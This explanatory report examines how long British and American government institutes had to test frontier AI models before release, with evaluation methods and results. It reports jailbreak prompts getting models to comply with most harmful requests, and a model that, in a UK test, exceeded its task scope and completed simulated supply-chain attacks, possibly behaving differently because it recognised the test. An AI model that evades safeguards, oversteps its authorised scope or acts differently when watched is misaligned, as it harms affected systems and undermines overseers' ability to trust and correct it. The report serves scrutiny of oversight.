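# How much time government testers have received before frontier model releases

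## Who tests frontier models for governments, and what does testing time mean?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and run their own safety tests. Since 2024, a British and an American government institute have also tested some of the models before their public release, which is usually called pre-deployment testing. The institutes' staff look for abilities that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and they try to get around the developer's built-in protections.

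Government testing of frontier models before release happens mostly by voluntary agreement. The developer decides when to give testers a working copy and when to release the model to users, and the time between those dates limits what the testers can do. Published accounts seldom give the number of days, and a phrase like "three weeks of testing" can mean several different things.

### The two institutes

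The British government launched its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled in the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the department had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute employed more than 30 technical researchers. It tested 16 models in its first year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). Some of those tests may have taken place after release, since the institute also tests models already on the market.

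Ministers gave the UK AI Safety Institute no power over developers. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, describes a body that "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe and will not be responsible for release decisions. Three months later, the institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) described its work as a "secondary check" in addition to the developer's own. In November 2024 the institute still had no basis in statute, according to Hersey, although the government had promised legislation. Without that legal basis, it could ask for a model and tell the developer what it found, but it could not demand access or delay a launch.

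On 14 February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

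The U.S. AI Safety Institute (US AISI) dates from the same week as the British institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. US AISI was to evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing them and work with the British institute.

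The Trump administration kept the body but changed its name and emphasis. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), stay within NIST, make "voluntary agreements" with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The centre has since been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A recent executive order, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is probably why the name changed.

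The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

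### What the developers promised

The first public promise came in June 2023, before either institute existed, when Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (The Next Web, 2023) pointed out that it was unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

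Five months later, at Bletchley, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies endorsed a statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The statement is weaker than its reputation. The companies "recognised the importance" of working with governments to test the next generation of models, and the participants agreed that this testing should happen both before and after deployment. But no company committed to hand over any particular model, and the statement doesn't specify a number of days for testing or any consequence for a bad result.

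Sunak described the outcome in stronger terms, calling it a landmark agreement on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released" and saying that the companies had granted Britain "privileged access". The UK government's press release presented the statement as a move away from leaving safety solely to the companies. The technology news site UKTN (2023) noted that day that nobody had made clear whether the plan was voluntary or binding. Much of the later dispute arose because the speeches went further than the text.

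The UK AI Safety Institute announced in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, and time was an issue almost at once. That month the Financial Times, as retold by China Daily (2024), quoted unnamed people close to the companies who wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. They urged the institute to work faster and noted that no law obliged the companies to change or delay a product because of its findings.

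In April Politico reported that most of the companies had not kept their word. According to a summary in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to give UK AISI a model before deployment, and only Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving UK AISI any time to test it first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules, and others at the laboratories worried about intellectual property leaks and slower releases.

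Readers of the newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed whether the companies had broken a promise. One suspected that Politico had garbled the story, since he had never seen a good source for the commitment. Another went back to Sunak's speech and the government's press release and concluded that the companies had probably made some verbal agreement and violated its spirit, but that no specific written commitment existed. He added that the companies had not denied making one when Politico asked them. The Bletchley text supports his reading. The UK AI Security Institute's May 2024 progress report is also consistent with it. In that report, Hogarth wrote that his staff had tested "a frontier model", in the singular, before its deployment, and described "real engagement" from the leading companies, but he did not name the model or its developer.

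The American agreements were more definite because they named the companies and the institute that would receive access before release. On 29 August 2024, US AISI signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" from each company "prior to and following their public release". The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements, in close collaboration with UK AISI. However, as Jackson (2024) explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the memoranda are not legally binding, and NIST's announcement does not specify how long before release the institute would receive access.

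The two institutes had already agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to a notice from the UK AI Security Institute, and they published their first joint results later that year. More recent American arrangements include CAISI's 2026 agreements and Executive Order 14409, which singles out models with strong cyber capabilities. The White House also finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News reported on it that September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

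### How a model reaches release

Developers build a model in stages before releasing it. The first stage is the initial training run, often called pre-training, in which a very large network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This can take months. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions poorly, because the developer has not yet trained it to do so.

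During training, engineers periodically save copies of the model, called checkpoints, to measure progress and to avoid losing all their work if hardware fails. Each checkpoint is a complete model, so anyone with the file and enough computing power can run and test it.

Next, in post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, rewards it for answers that people or other models rate higher, and sets it mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. The developer also trains it to use tools, such as a web browser or a command line. This stage produces further checkpoints, and two of them a few weeks apart may differ a good deal in what they can do.

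Post-training teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Outside the model, separate filters check what users send and what the model answers, and monitoring systems look for patterns of abuse. The developer can turn off or tighten a filter without changing the model, but changing what the model refuses usually takes more training. UK AISI's staff therefore ask for more than one version. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a blog post published before the institute was renamed the UK AI Security Institute, lists the version that users will receive, a "helpful only" version without the training to refuse, and the ability to turn the other safeguards on and off. Testers need the users' version to see whether the safeguards hold, and the "helpful only" version to see what the model could do if they failed.

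Developers also often release a model in stages, for example first to their own staff, then to selected customers, and later to everyone. The amount of time "before release" therefore depends on which stage counts as the release. Some models never reach the last stage. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws.

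Outside testers can start early on an unfinished model, which may lack many of its safeguards, or wait for the release version. If they wait, they can begin only once the model is finished, which is usually when the developer wants to launch it.

### Four lengths of time

The simplest measure of testing time is the access window, the number of days between the testers' first working access and the release. It is usually the largest and most flattering figure, because it includes weekends, technical faults and report writing.

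Running the tests can take much less time than the whole evaluation. In its blog post, UK AISI divided its tests into three tiers. Light, automated tests take a few days to run, but the process takes one to two weeks once staff have checked and reported the results. Standard tests, which add manual work by experts, take one to two weeks, and the most in-depth tests take several weeks. UK AISI described these tiers as an ideal it was working towards. To save time, staff write their experiments and even a draft of the report before they start working with the model, so the number of testing days also understates the work involved.

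The third quantity is the time between the delivery of the findings and the release, which determines whether the developer can act on them. The fourth is the age of the tested version at release, meaning the number of days since the developer saved the checkpoint that the testers used. An old checkpoint is not a problem if little has changed since, but the testers may not be able to tell.

An invented case shows how these come apart. Suppose that a developer plans to release a model on Monday 22 June.

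| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 25 May | The developer saves the checkpoint that the testers will use |
| Monday 1 June | The testers get their first working access |
| 1 to 3 June | They connect their tools and sort out usage limits |
| 4 to 17 June | They test, on ten working days |
| Monday 15 June | The developer saves a newer checkpoint, which becomes the release version |
| 18 to 19 June | The testers check their results and send their findings on Friday evening |
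| Monday 22 June | The developer releases the model |

Testers have access for 21 days and spend 10 of them testing. The developer then has 3 days before release to act on the findings, and two of those are a weekend. The tested version is 28 days old at release, and users receive a different one. The developer could truthfully describe this schedule as three weeks' access, while a critic could truthfully call it three days' notice. In that time the developer might adjust a filter or postpone the launch, but it could hardly retrain the model and have it tested again.

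UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions sufficiently similar to the one the developer would deploy. This would give testers more days and leave more time to respond, but the version they tested would be older. The institute said it was an open scientific question how similar a proxy needs to be.

### Where the dates come from

The institutes' reports are good first-hand evidence of what the testers did, but they give little information about dates. UK AISI keeps its methods confidential and publishes only a selection of its results, and the two joint reports of 2024 describe the access only as "limited". According to the Associated Press report in América TeVé, the American centre suddenly stopped publishing its reports on certain systems, and Congress began asking why in August 2026. A report's publication date is a poor substitute for testing dates.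 UK AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), but that interval does not show when testing began.

Developers publish system cards to report on their own models' tests and risks. Only the developer is sure to know every date from the saving of the checkpoint to the launch, but it also has a reason to make outside scrutiny look thorough. Precise dates and numbers of days in a system card deserve a fair amount of trust because the testers could contradict them, but words like "extensive" deserve very little.

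Testers who give their own accounts can say when their access began to work and how many days they used. They may not know what the developer changed afterwards. They also depend on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model, so there is reason to expect them to be tactful.

Anonymous accounts in the press sometimes provide the only figure for testing time, particularly where a developer cut it short. The sources have a grievance or an interest, often speak from memory, and rarely specify whether "a week" means a week of access or a week of work. Some accounts reach the reader second-hand, as Politico's report does through the Center for AI Safety. Such an account can show that people inside a company thought the time was too short, but the number of days needs a second source.

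## How long did the institutes have with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1?

On 20 June 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its most capable model at the time, and disclosed that UK AISI had tested it before release. Two months earlier, Politico had reported that Anthropic left the institute out of the launch of Claude 3. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called sharing the model "a rare move" and wrote that the institute was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind so far.

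Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the safety report that came with the launch, has one sentence on the test itself: UK AISI tested "a near-final model" and passed its results to US AISI under a memorandum of understanding. Anthropic did not disclose the test's dates or length, or the institute's methods or results. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that it had "recently provided" the model to UK AISI and that the institute had completed its tests. "Recently" suggests weeks rather than months, but it is too vague for a more precise estimate.

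The depth of the test is also uncertain. In a forum post on launch day, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that UK AISI had received only "maximally shallow access", because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. Anthropic also described its techniques for getting answers from a model that would normally refuse as "internal", which suggested to him that the institute did not have them. He pointed out that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. If he was right, UK AISI was testing a model that refused many of the relevant questions, and could easily have underestimated what the model knew.

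This is an argument from silence, and the silence has other possible explanations. Anthropic was just as brief about METR, an American non-profit that also tried the model before release, and UK AISI prefers to keep its methods confidential. Later work suggests that refusals were not much of an obstacle to the institute's staff. In October 2024 they reused an attack prompt they had written earlier against the June model. The prompt got that model to comply with 98.7% of the harmful requests they took from a public list. But they did not date the prompt, so they may have written it after the June launch.

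### A "limited period"

More information is available from the autumn, when both institutes tested the same models and published what they had done. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in November 2024 that it had carried out "several joint testing exercises" with the American government since April. *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (MLex, 2024) reports that the first published results covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October under the same name as the June model. The second set covered o1, a model OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering and released on 5 December.

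In the Sonnet technical report, US AISI and UK AISI state that they ran their tests "during a limited period of access" before the public release. The o1 technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) uses the same phrase. Neither report gives the start date, the end date or the number of days of access. The institutes also published a shorter summary of each test, and the summaries are no more specific.

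The institutes didn't report how many days they had with the models, though they reported much shorter times exactly. US AISI cut off any command in its cyber tests after 180 seconds and gave each tool ten minutes in its machine-learning tests. It also reported how many attempts the model had at each task and how many messages it could use, so the omission doesn't reflect a general lack of care. The institutes gave no reason for leaving out the number of days. The companies may have wanted it kept private, or nobody may have thought it mattered.

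TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) also does not report how long UK AISI had with the two models, although it draws on interviews with the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and on unnamed people with knowledge of the tests. It names three models that the institute tested before launch: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The Gemini test had not been public before. Gemini Ultra is probably the unnamed "frontier model" in Hogarth's May 2024 progress report, since Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only company that had kept its word by April of that year.

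TIME reports that the British government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network and the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request once they realised that they could run their tests through a chat interface. The testers therefore connected to the companies' computers, which raised the worry that company staff could watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. Instead, they would ask about a harmless virus, for example, and assume that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice on it could do the same for a dangerous one.

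This arrangement protected the tests, but it probably also makes it harder to establish how long they took. A company that keeps no logs knows when it gave the testers access and when it launched the model, but it may not know how many days they worked in between.

### What the institutes did with the time

Many of the tests treated the model as an agent. The testers' software, called an agent scaffold, sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of all earlier steps. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a command to type. The software runs the command inside a sealed-off virtual computer, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. This repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches the message limit.

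Such a set-up can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's ability. The software may misread a correctly chosen command because of a stray character, or a tool may time out. A tester who didn't notice would score the model too low, so the institutes spent part of their access period looking for these faults. For the upgraded Sonnet they describe four steps:

1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a "development set", a group of practice tasks separate from the ones that counted, and read through the results by hand for signs of trouble.
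2. They changed the prompts and the virtual computers to fix what they had found.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results and prepared a report. At this point they found and corrected a few more bugs in the test tasks.

The practice tasks matter because tuning the software on the real tasks would fit it to their answers. Some faults still appeared only in the full run. UK AISI had to fix its Python tool, which had begun to time out after a change elsewhere in its systems, and tell the model the name of the computer it was supposed to attack. In a few cases the model had solved a task but submitted the answer in the wrong format, so staff checked these by hand and counted them as correct.

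Testing o1 took more steps. The version the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from its errors. They then ran the full set of tests and found that some problems remained. Staff went back to the practice tasks, reduced the failures and ran the full set again. The results in the report come from this second run.

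The institutes say that all of this, including preparing a report, took place during the access period. Testing must therefore have taken fewer days than the access period lasted, though the institutes give neither number.

We can infer very little about how long the institutes had from the amount of testing they did. In one group of tests on the upgraded Sonnet, US AISI gave the model five attempts at each of nine machine-learning tasks, and most attempts finished within four hours. Running 45 four-hour attempts one after another would take seven and a half days, but a tester could run them all at once on many virtual computers in an afternoon. US AISI could also have run the model's 400 attempts at its cybersecurity tasks in parallel, as long as the developer allowed enough traffic.

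Human labour is harder to speed up. UK AISI's staff read at least 80 randomly chosen answers for nearly every combination of model, question set and attack in their safeguard tests. They also worked by hand through three cybersecurity tasks with the upgraded Sonnet, giving it hints or correcting its course to find out how much help it needed. One task required breaking into a system through three separate flaws. The model regularly found two but could not exploit the third, even with hints. The o1 report contains no exercise of this kind by UK AISI, but specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI by reading transcripts of o1's attempts. All this would have taken a team at least several days, and it could have taken a small team several weeks.

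### What they found

The institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet in four domains: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They tested o1 in the first three. They do not explain why they left out safeguards, but the version of o1 they tested did not yet have all the safeguards OpenAI planned for release. Each institute ran its own tests, and both compared each new model with models already on the market.

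US AISI used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. In each, the model must break into a system or a piece of code and find a hidden string of text, the "flag". UK AISI used 47 similar challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately, partly to keep the answers out of models' training data. Its experts rated the challenges by the skill they require. A "technical non-expert" is someone like a software engineer without security training, and a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years in the profession. The cybersecurity scores below are Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts.

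| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks, technical non-expert level (UK AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks, apprentice level (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models, average score (US AISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
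| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The best reference model for o1 was often the upgraded Sonnet itself, which by then was on sale.

The clearest new finding about o1 came from Cybench, where it solved 18 of 40 challenges (45%). These included every challenge that any of the other models solved and three more, all in cryptography. With so few challenges the margin of error is wide, about eight percentage points either way for each model, but the three extra challenges are a concrete difference. No model in either report solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

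On UK AISI's own tasks, o1 did no better than the upgraded Sonnet, and one of o1's scores is in doubt. The summary at the start of the technical report's cybersecurity part gives 46% at apprentice level for both o1 and the best reference model. The detailed results later in the report give o1 36%, a difference of about one task, and so does US AISI and UK AISI's shorter account, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Two sources against one favours 36%, but that figure doesn't fit the 13 apprentice tasks counted in the results section, where five successes would make 38% and six would make 46%. Five out of 14 would make 36%, and the Sonnet report counted 14 apprentice tasks, so perhaps the count changed between drafts and somebody updated only some of the figures.

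The upgraded Sonnet's own scores also changed between the two reports, rising from 36% to 46% at apprentice level and from 32.5% to 35% on Cybench, but falling from 57% to 49% in US AISI's machine-learning tests. US AISI had changed the limits on messages and running time in the machine-learning tests, and both institutes had kept adjusting their software. A gap of several points between two models in the table may therefore reflect the set-up as much as the models.

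Only US AISI's biology results are public, because UK AISI withheld its own. US AISI asked each model 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical laboratory research. Without tools, both models did worse than human experts except at reading tables in research papers. Software for handling genetic sequences greatly improved their results on questions about DNA and proteins. With it, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on those questions, and o1 came close.

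The safeguard tests had the least reassuring results. UK AISI reused the attack prompt it had written for the June model, unchanged, on the upgraded Sonnet. The model complied with 77.8% of the harmful requests at the first attempt, and with 97.8% at least once in five attempts. Another simple attack, aimed at the model as an agent, raised its compliance with malicious tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. US AISI found that variants of publicly known attacks got the model to comply with most harmful requests in every category it tested. The institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

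These results are substantial enough to show that the institutes had time for a serious set of tests, but not that they had time to find everything important. The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned against treating them as a judgement on whether either model was safe to release.

### What the surrounding dates can and cannot tell

Both technical reports state that the institutes shared their "initial findings" with the developer before the model's release. The shorter accounts of the two tests, including US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, refer only to "the findings". "Initial findings" is probably more accurate, since technical reports of this length take time to finish, but it does not show how much of the published material Anthropic and OpenAI had seen when they launched the models.

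It also does not state how long they had to respond. TIME adds that UK AISI, citing security and intellectual property, often does not disclose whether companies have acted on its findings.

The public received the results later than the developers did. The institutes published their results on the upgraded Sonnet on 19 November, 28 days after its release, and those on o1 on 18 December, 13 days after its release. Neither gap indicates how long the institutes had access, because editing, legal checks and the companies' own review can all delay publication.

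The Sonnet report gives two release dates for the model, and the earlier one is most likely a mistake. The introduction gives 22 October 2024, but a later section gives 10 October. The sentence with the earlier date describes the version "released" that day and available through Anthropic's public service, but the technical name it gives for that version ends in 20241022, the date of 22 October. The institutes' shorter account also gives 22 October. Nothing in the report supports reading 10 October as the day the testers received the model, which would have given them 12 days. Even if 10 October did mark some real event, it could just as well be the day Anthropic saved the model, the day access began or the day testing ended, and each of these would imply a different window.

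US AISI signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024, 54 days before the release of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 98 days before the release of o1. If those agreements first gave US AISI access to unreleased models, those are the longest periods it could have had each model before release. This is a loose inference, and the limit doesn't apply to UK AISI, which had received a model from Anthropic before the agreements existed.

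The work the institutes did suggests they had at least several days. Based on UK AISI's target times for its standard and in-depth tests, the joint tests would have taken between one week and about a month. This is a reasonable guess at how long the institutes needed, but it isn't evidence of how long Anthropic and OpenAI gave them.

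## How early have governments been given later models?

The 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 at least made clear that the institutes tested both models before release. The institutes have not always received later models before release. Google gave UK AISI one of its strongest 2025 models only after releasing it to the public, while OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its September 2026 launch. For most other models, outsiders can learn whether an institute had early access, but seldom how early.

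### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which anyone could use for free. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, describes it as arguably the most capable model any company had released by then. Google published nothing that day about safety testing.

On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had undergone "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" and that a safety report was coming. The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the company had not published a report because it considered the release "experimental". Google had still not published a report by 9 April, and according to PauseAI, it did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether UK AISI had been involved.

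The spokesperson's statement may well have been accurate, since a company can do all its "pre-release testing" itself, though a hurried reader might take "assurance evaluations" to mean outside testing. Google's later documents added little. One update mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them, according to TIME. A longer safety report seems to have appeared only in late June, months after the full version of the model, according to an August article in Fortune (2025).

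Google DeepMind did not say whether it had shared the model with UK AISI until five months after the launch, when a group of British lawmakers accused it of a breach of trust in an open letter. A spokesperson then told TIME that the company had shared the model with UK AISI and with outside experts, including the testing firm Apollo Research. Google had given UK AISI the model only after releasing it on 25 March.

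Google's statement is strong evidence, because the company knew the dates first-hand and had no reason to invent an unflattering one. UK AISI therefore had zero days of access before release. Google didn't say in the statement how soon after 25 March the institute received the model.

Google explained the missing report by calling the model "experimental". That label did not reduce the harm the model could do, because anyone could already use it, and Google itself treated 25 March as the release date when it answered TIME. One could defend the missing government test in the same way, since a company that still expects to change a model might reasonably wait and invite testers before the full release. The lawmakers' letter asked Google to define deployment clearly, which would settle such arguments in advance.

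A year earlier, Politico had identified Google DeepMind as the only company that had shared a model early. The arrangement was voluntary, so the company could still withhold its next model.

Google has since made more formal agreements with both governments. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a partnership with Britain that included closer work with UK AISI on safety research. UK AISI described its part as a research memorandum, which does not in itself guarantee early access to Gemini models. Google DeepMind's May 2026 agreement with the American centre does cover testing before release.

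### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested Astra before its public release. The institute gave Astra a simulated security exercise, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, to see whether it would stay within the limits of the task. In 29.2% of runs, Astra went beyond them and completed a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people rely on. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of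 runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still did it occasionally after the institute rewrote the instructions to define the scope more exactly.

The attacks involved no real systems. UK AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, since the model may have detected signs that its environment was artificial and behaved differently as a result.

The UK AI Security Institute published these findings on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. OpenAI's safety overview, published on launch day, was more favourable. It described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI and UK AISI used different tests. But a customer deciding in early September whether to let Astra work unsupervised would have wanted both sets of results.

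It is unclear whether OpenAI knew about the supply-chain result by 3 September, but it almost certainly had other results from the institute by then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on launch day, includes four UK AISI tests of how well people can monitor the model by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning. In one, the institute measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that Astra can solve without writing out any reasoning. The result was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

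OpenAI edited the card several times in September, but its changelog doesn't list these tests as an addition, so the card most likely included them from the start. If so, UK AISI had the model early enough to run the tests and report the results before 3 September. This may not have taken long, since none of the four tests required the model to act as an agent.

The card also shows a gap between the end of training and the launch. OpenAI wrote at least two of its alignment tests after Astra finished training and ran them before release. Outsiders could have tested the fully trained model during that time, but the length of the gap is unknown.

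Some test dates are available for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* states that UK AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November 2026 and that OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month. TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* states that OpenAI also said the institute had tested a pre-launch version, and it places the launch two weeks before UK AISI published its results on 1 December. The test therefore ended only a few days before the release.

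The dates apply to a single exercise, an attack on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. If UK AISI started it on its first day with the model, the access window was about a week. The institute may have run other tests first, so a week is a rough minimum.

The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours. At that pace, 12 consecutive attempts would take almost eight days, so UK AISI must have run some in parallel to finish in four. It could also start immediately because it had already spent five months building the exercise with the security company SpecterOps.

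### Other launches

There is less evidence about other models. In 2025 CAISI received "early access" to ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre's staff used this access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version and found two security flaws. OpenAI could still fairly say that the government had access before release.

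In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published alignment tests of three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "a pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. A snapshot is a checkpoint, so the institute had an early version of Opus 4.5, but how early is unclear from that description.

OpenAI changed the safeguards on GPT-5.5, a model from spring 2026, after UK AISI had tested them. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an article in the publication Transformer, reports that UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that works for many different requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. However, UK AISI could not verify the final configuration that users received, possibly because it ran out of time or because something was wrong with the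 version it was given.

The table below lists these tests in order of release, with what the named source reports about timing.

| Model | Release | Institute | Reported timing of access or testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | UK AISI | Access only after release | TIME |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | CAISI | "Early access", then an attack on the released version | OpenAI |
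| Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 | August and September 2025 | UK AISI | Tested by 26 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | Pre-release snapshot tested | UK AI Security Institute |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | UK AISI | "Pre-deployment" testing | UK AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | UK AISI | Safeguards tested, final configuration not verified | Transformer |
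| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | UK AISI | Tested by December 2026, for comparison with newer models | Diario TI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | UK AISI | Tested before public release | Help Net Security |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | UK AISI | One exercise on a pre-release version, 10 to 13 November | Diario TI |

Only the last row gives the days on which an institute was testing. The dates for the other rows may still be public, in a system card or one of the institutes' longer posts. The list may also be incomplete. Developers often acknowledge government tests in their system cards, so an institute may have tested a model missing from the list, such as Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 or Claude Fable 5, before its release.

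### When a release has no single date

When a model is released in stages, it is unclear when the access window ends. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to a limited group of companies in critical industries so that they could prepare for its capabilities.

The UK AI Security Institute calls its test of Mythos Preview "pre-deployment". This is a natural description if deployment means the day the partners received the model, in which case the pre-deployment period ended with the April announcement. If deployment means public release, the period continued after April with no end date, and the institute did later receive a newer checkpoint.

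Even when a model eventually reaches everyone, the length of the testers' window can vary widely depending on which release the developer counts. Suppose testers get a model on 1 March, selected partners on 15 March, business customers on 1 May and the public on 1 June. The window is then 14, 61 or 92 days. A developer that wants to look careful will be tempted to count the public release.

The right end date depends on the harm in question. For the risk that a stranger will use the model to plan an attack, it is the day strangers can get the model. For the risk that the model will do damage on its own while carrying out a task, it is the first day anyone gives it real work, which may be well before any customer has it. OpenAI's staff were using Astra models before the public launch. The company's system card describes a period of restricted internal use, then wider availability to employees.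 UK AISI's finding that Astra sometimes attacked systems outside its task was relevant to those employees too, and a test "before public release" may have come too late for them.

Developers can also release a model's abilities in steps. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets approved users get more help with security work than ordinary customers can. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards on high-risk cyber requests and required additional security checks for broader access. A model released this way has one release date for the restricted version and potentially another for the more dangerous one.

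Staged release lets government testers keep working while relatively few people have the model, and the developer can still act on their findings before the next stage. This helps only if the developer is willing to hold back the next stage when the findings are bad. Partners who have built the model into their own work will also press to keep it.

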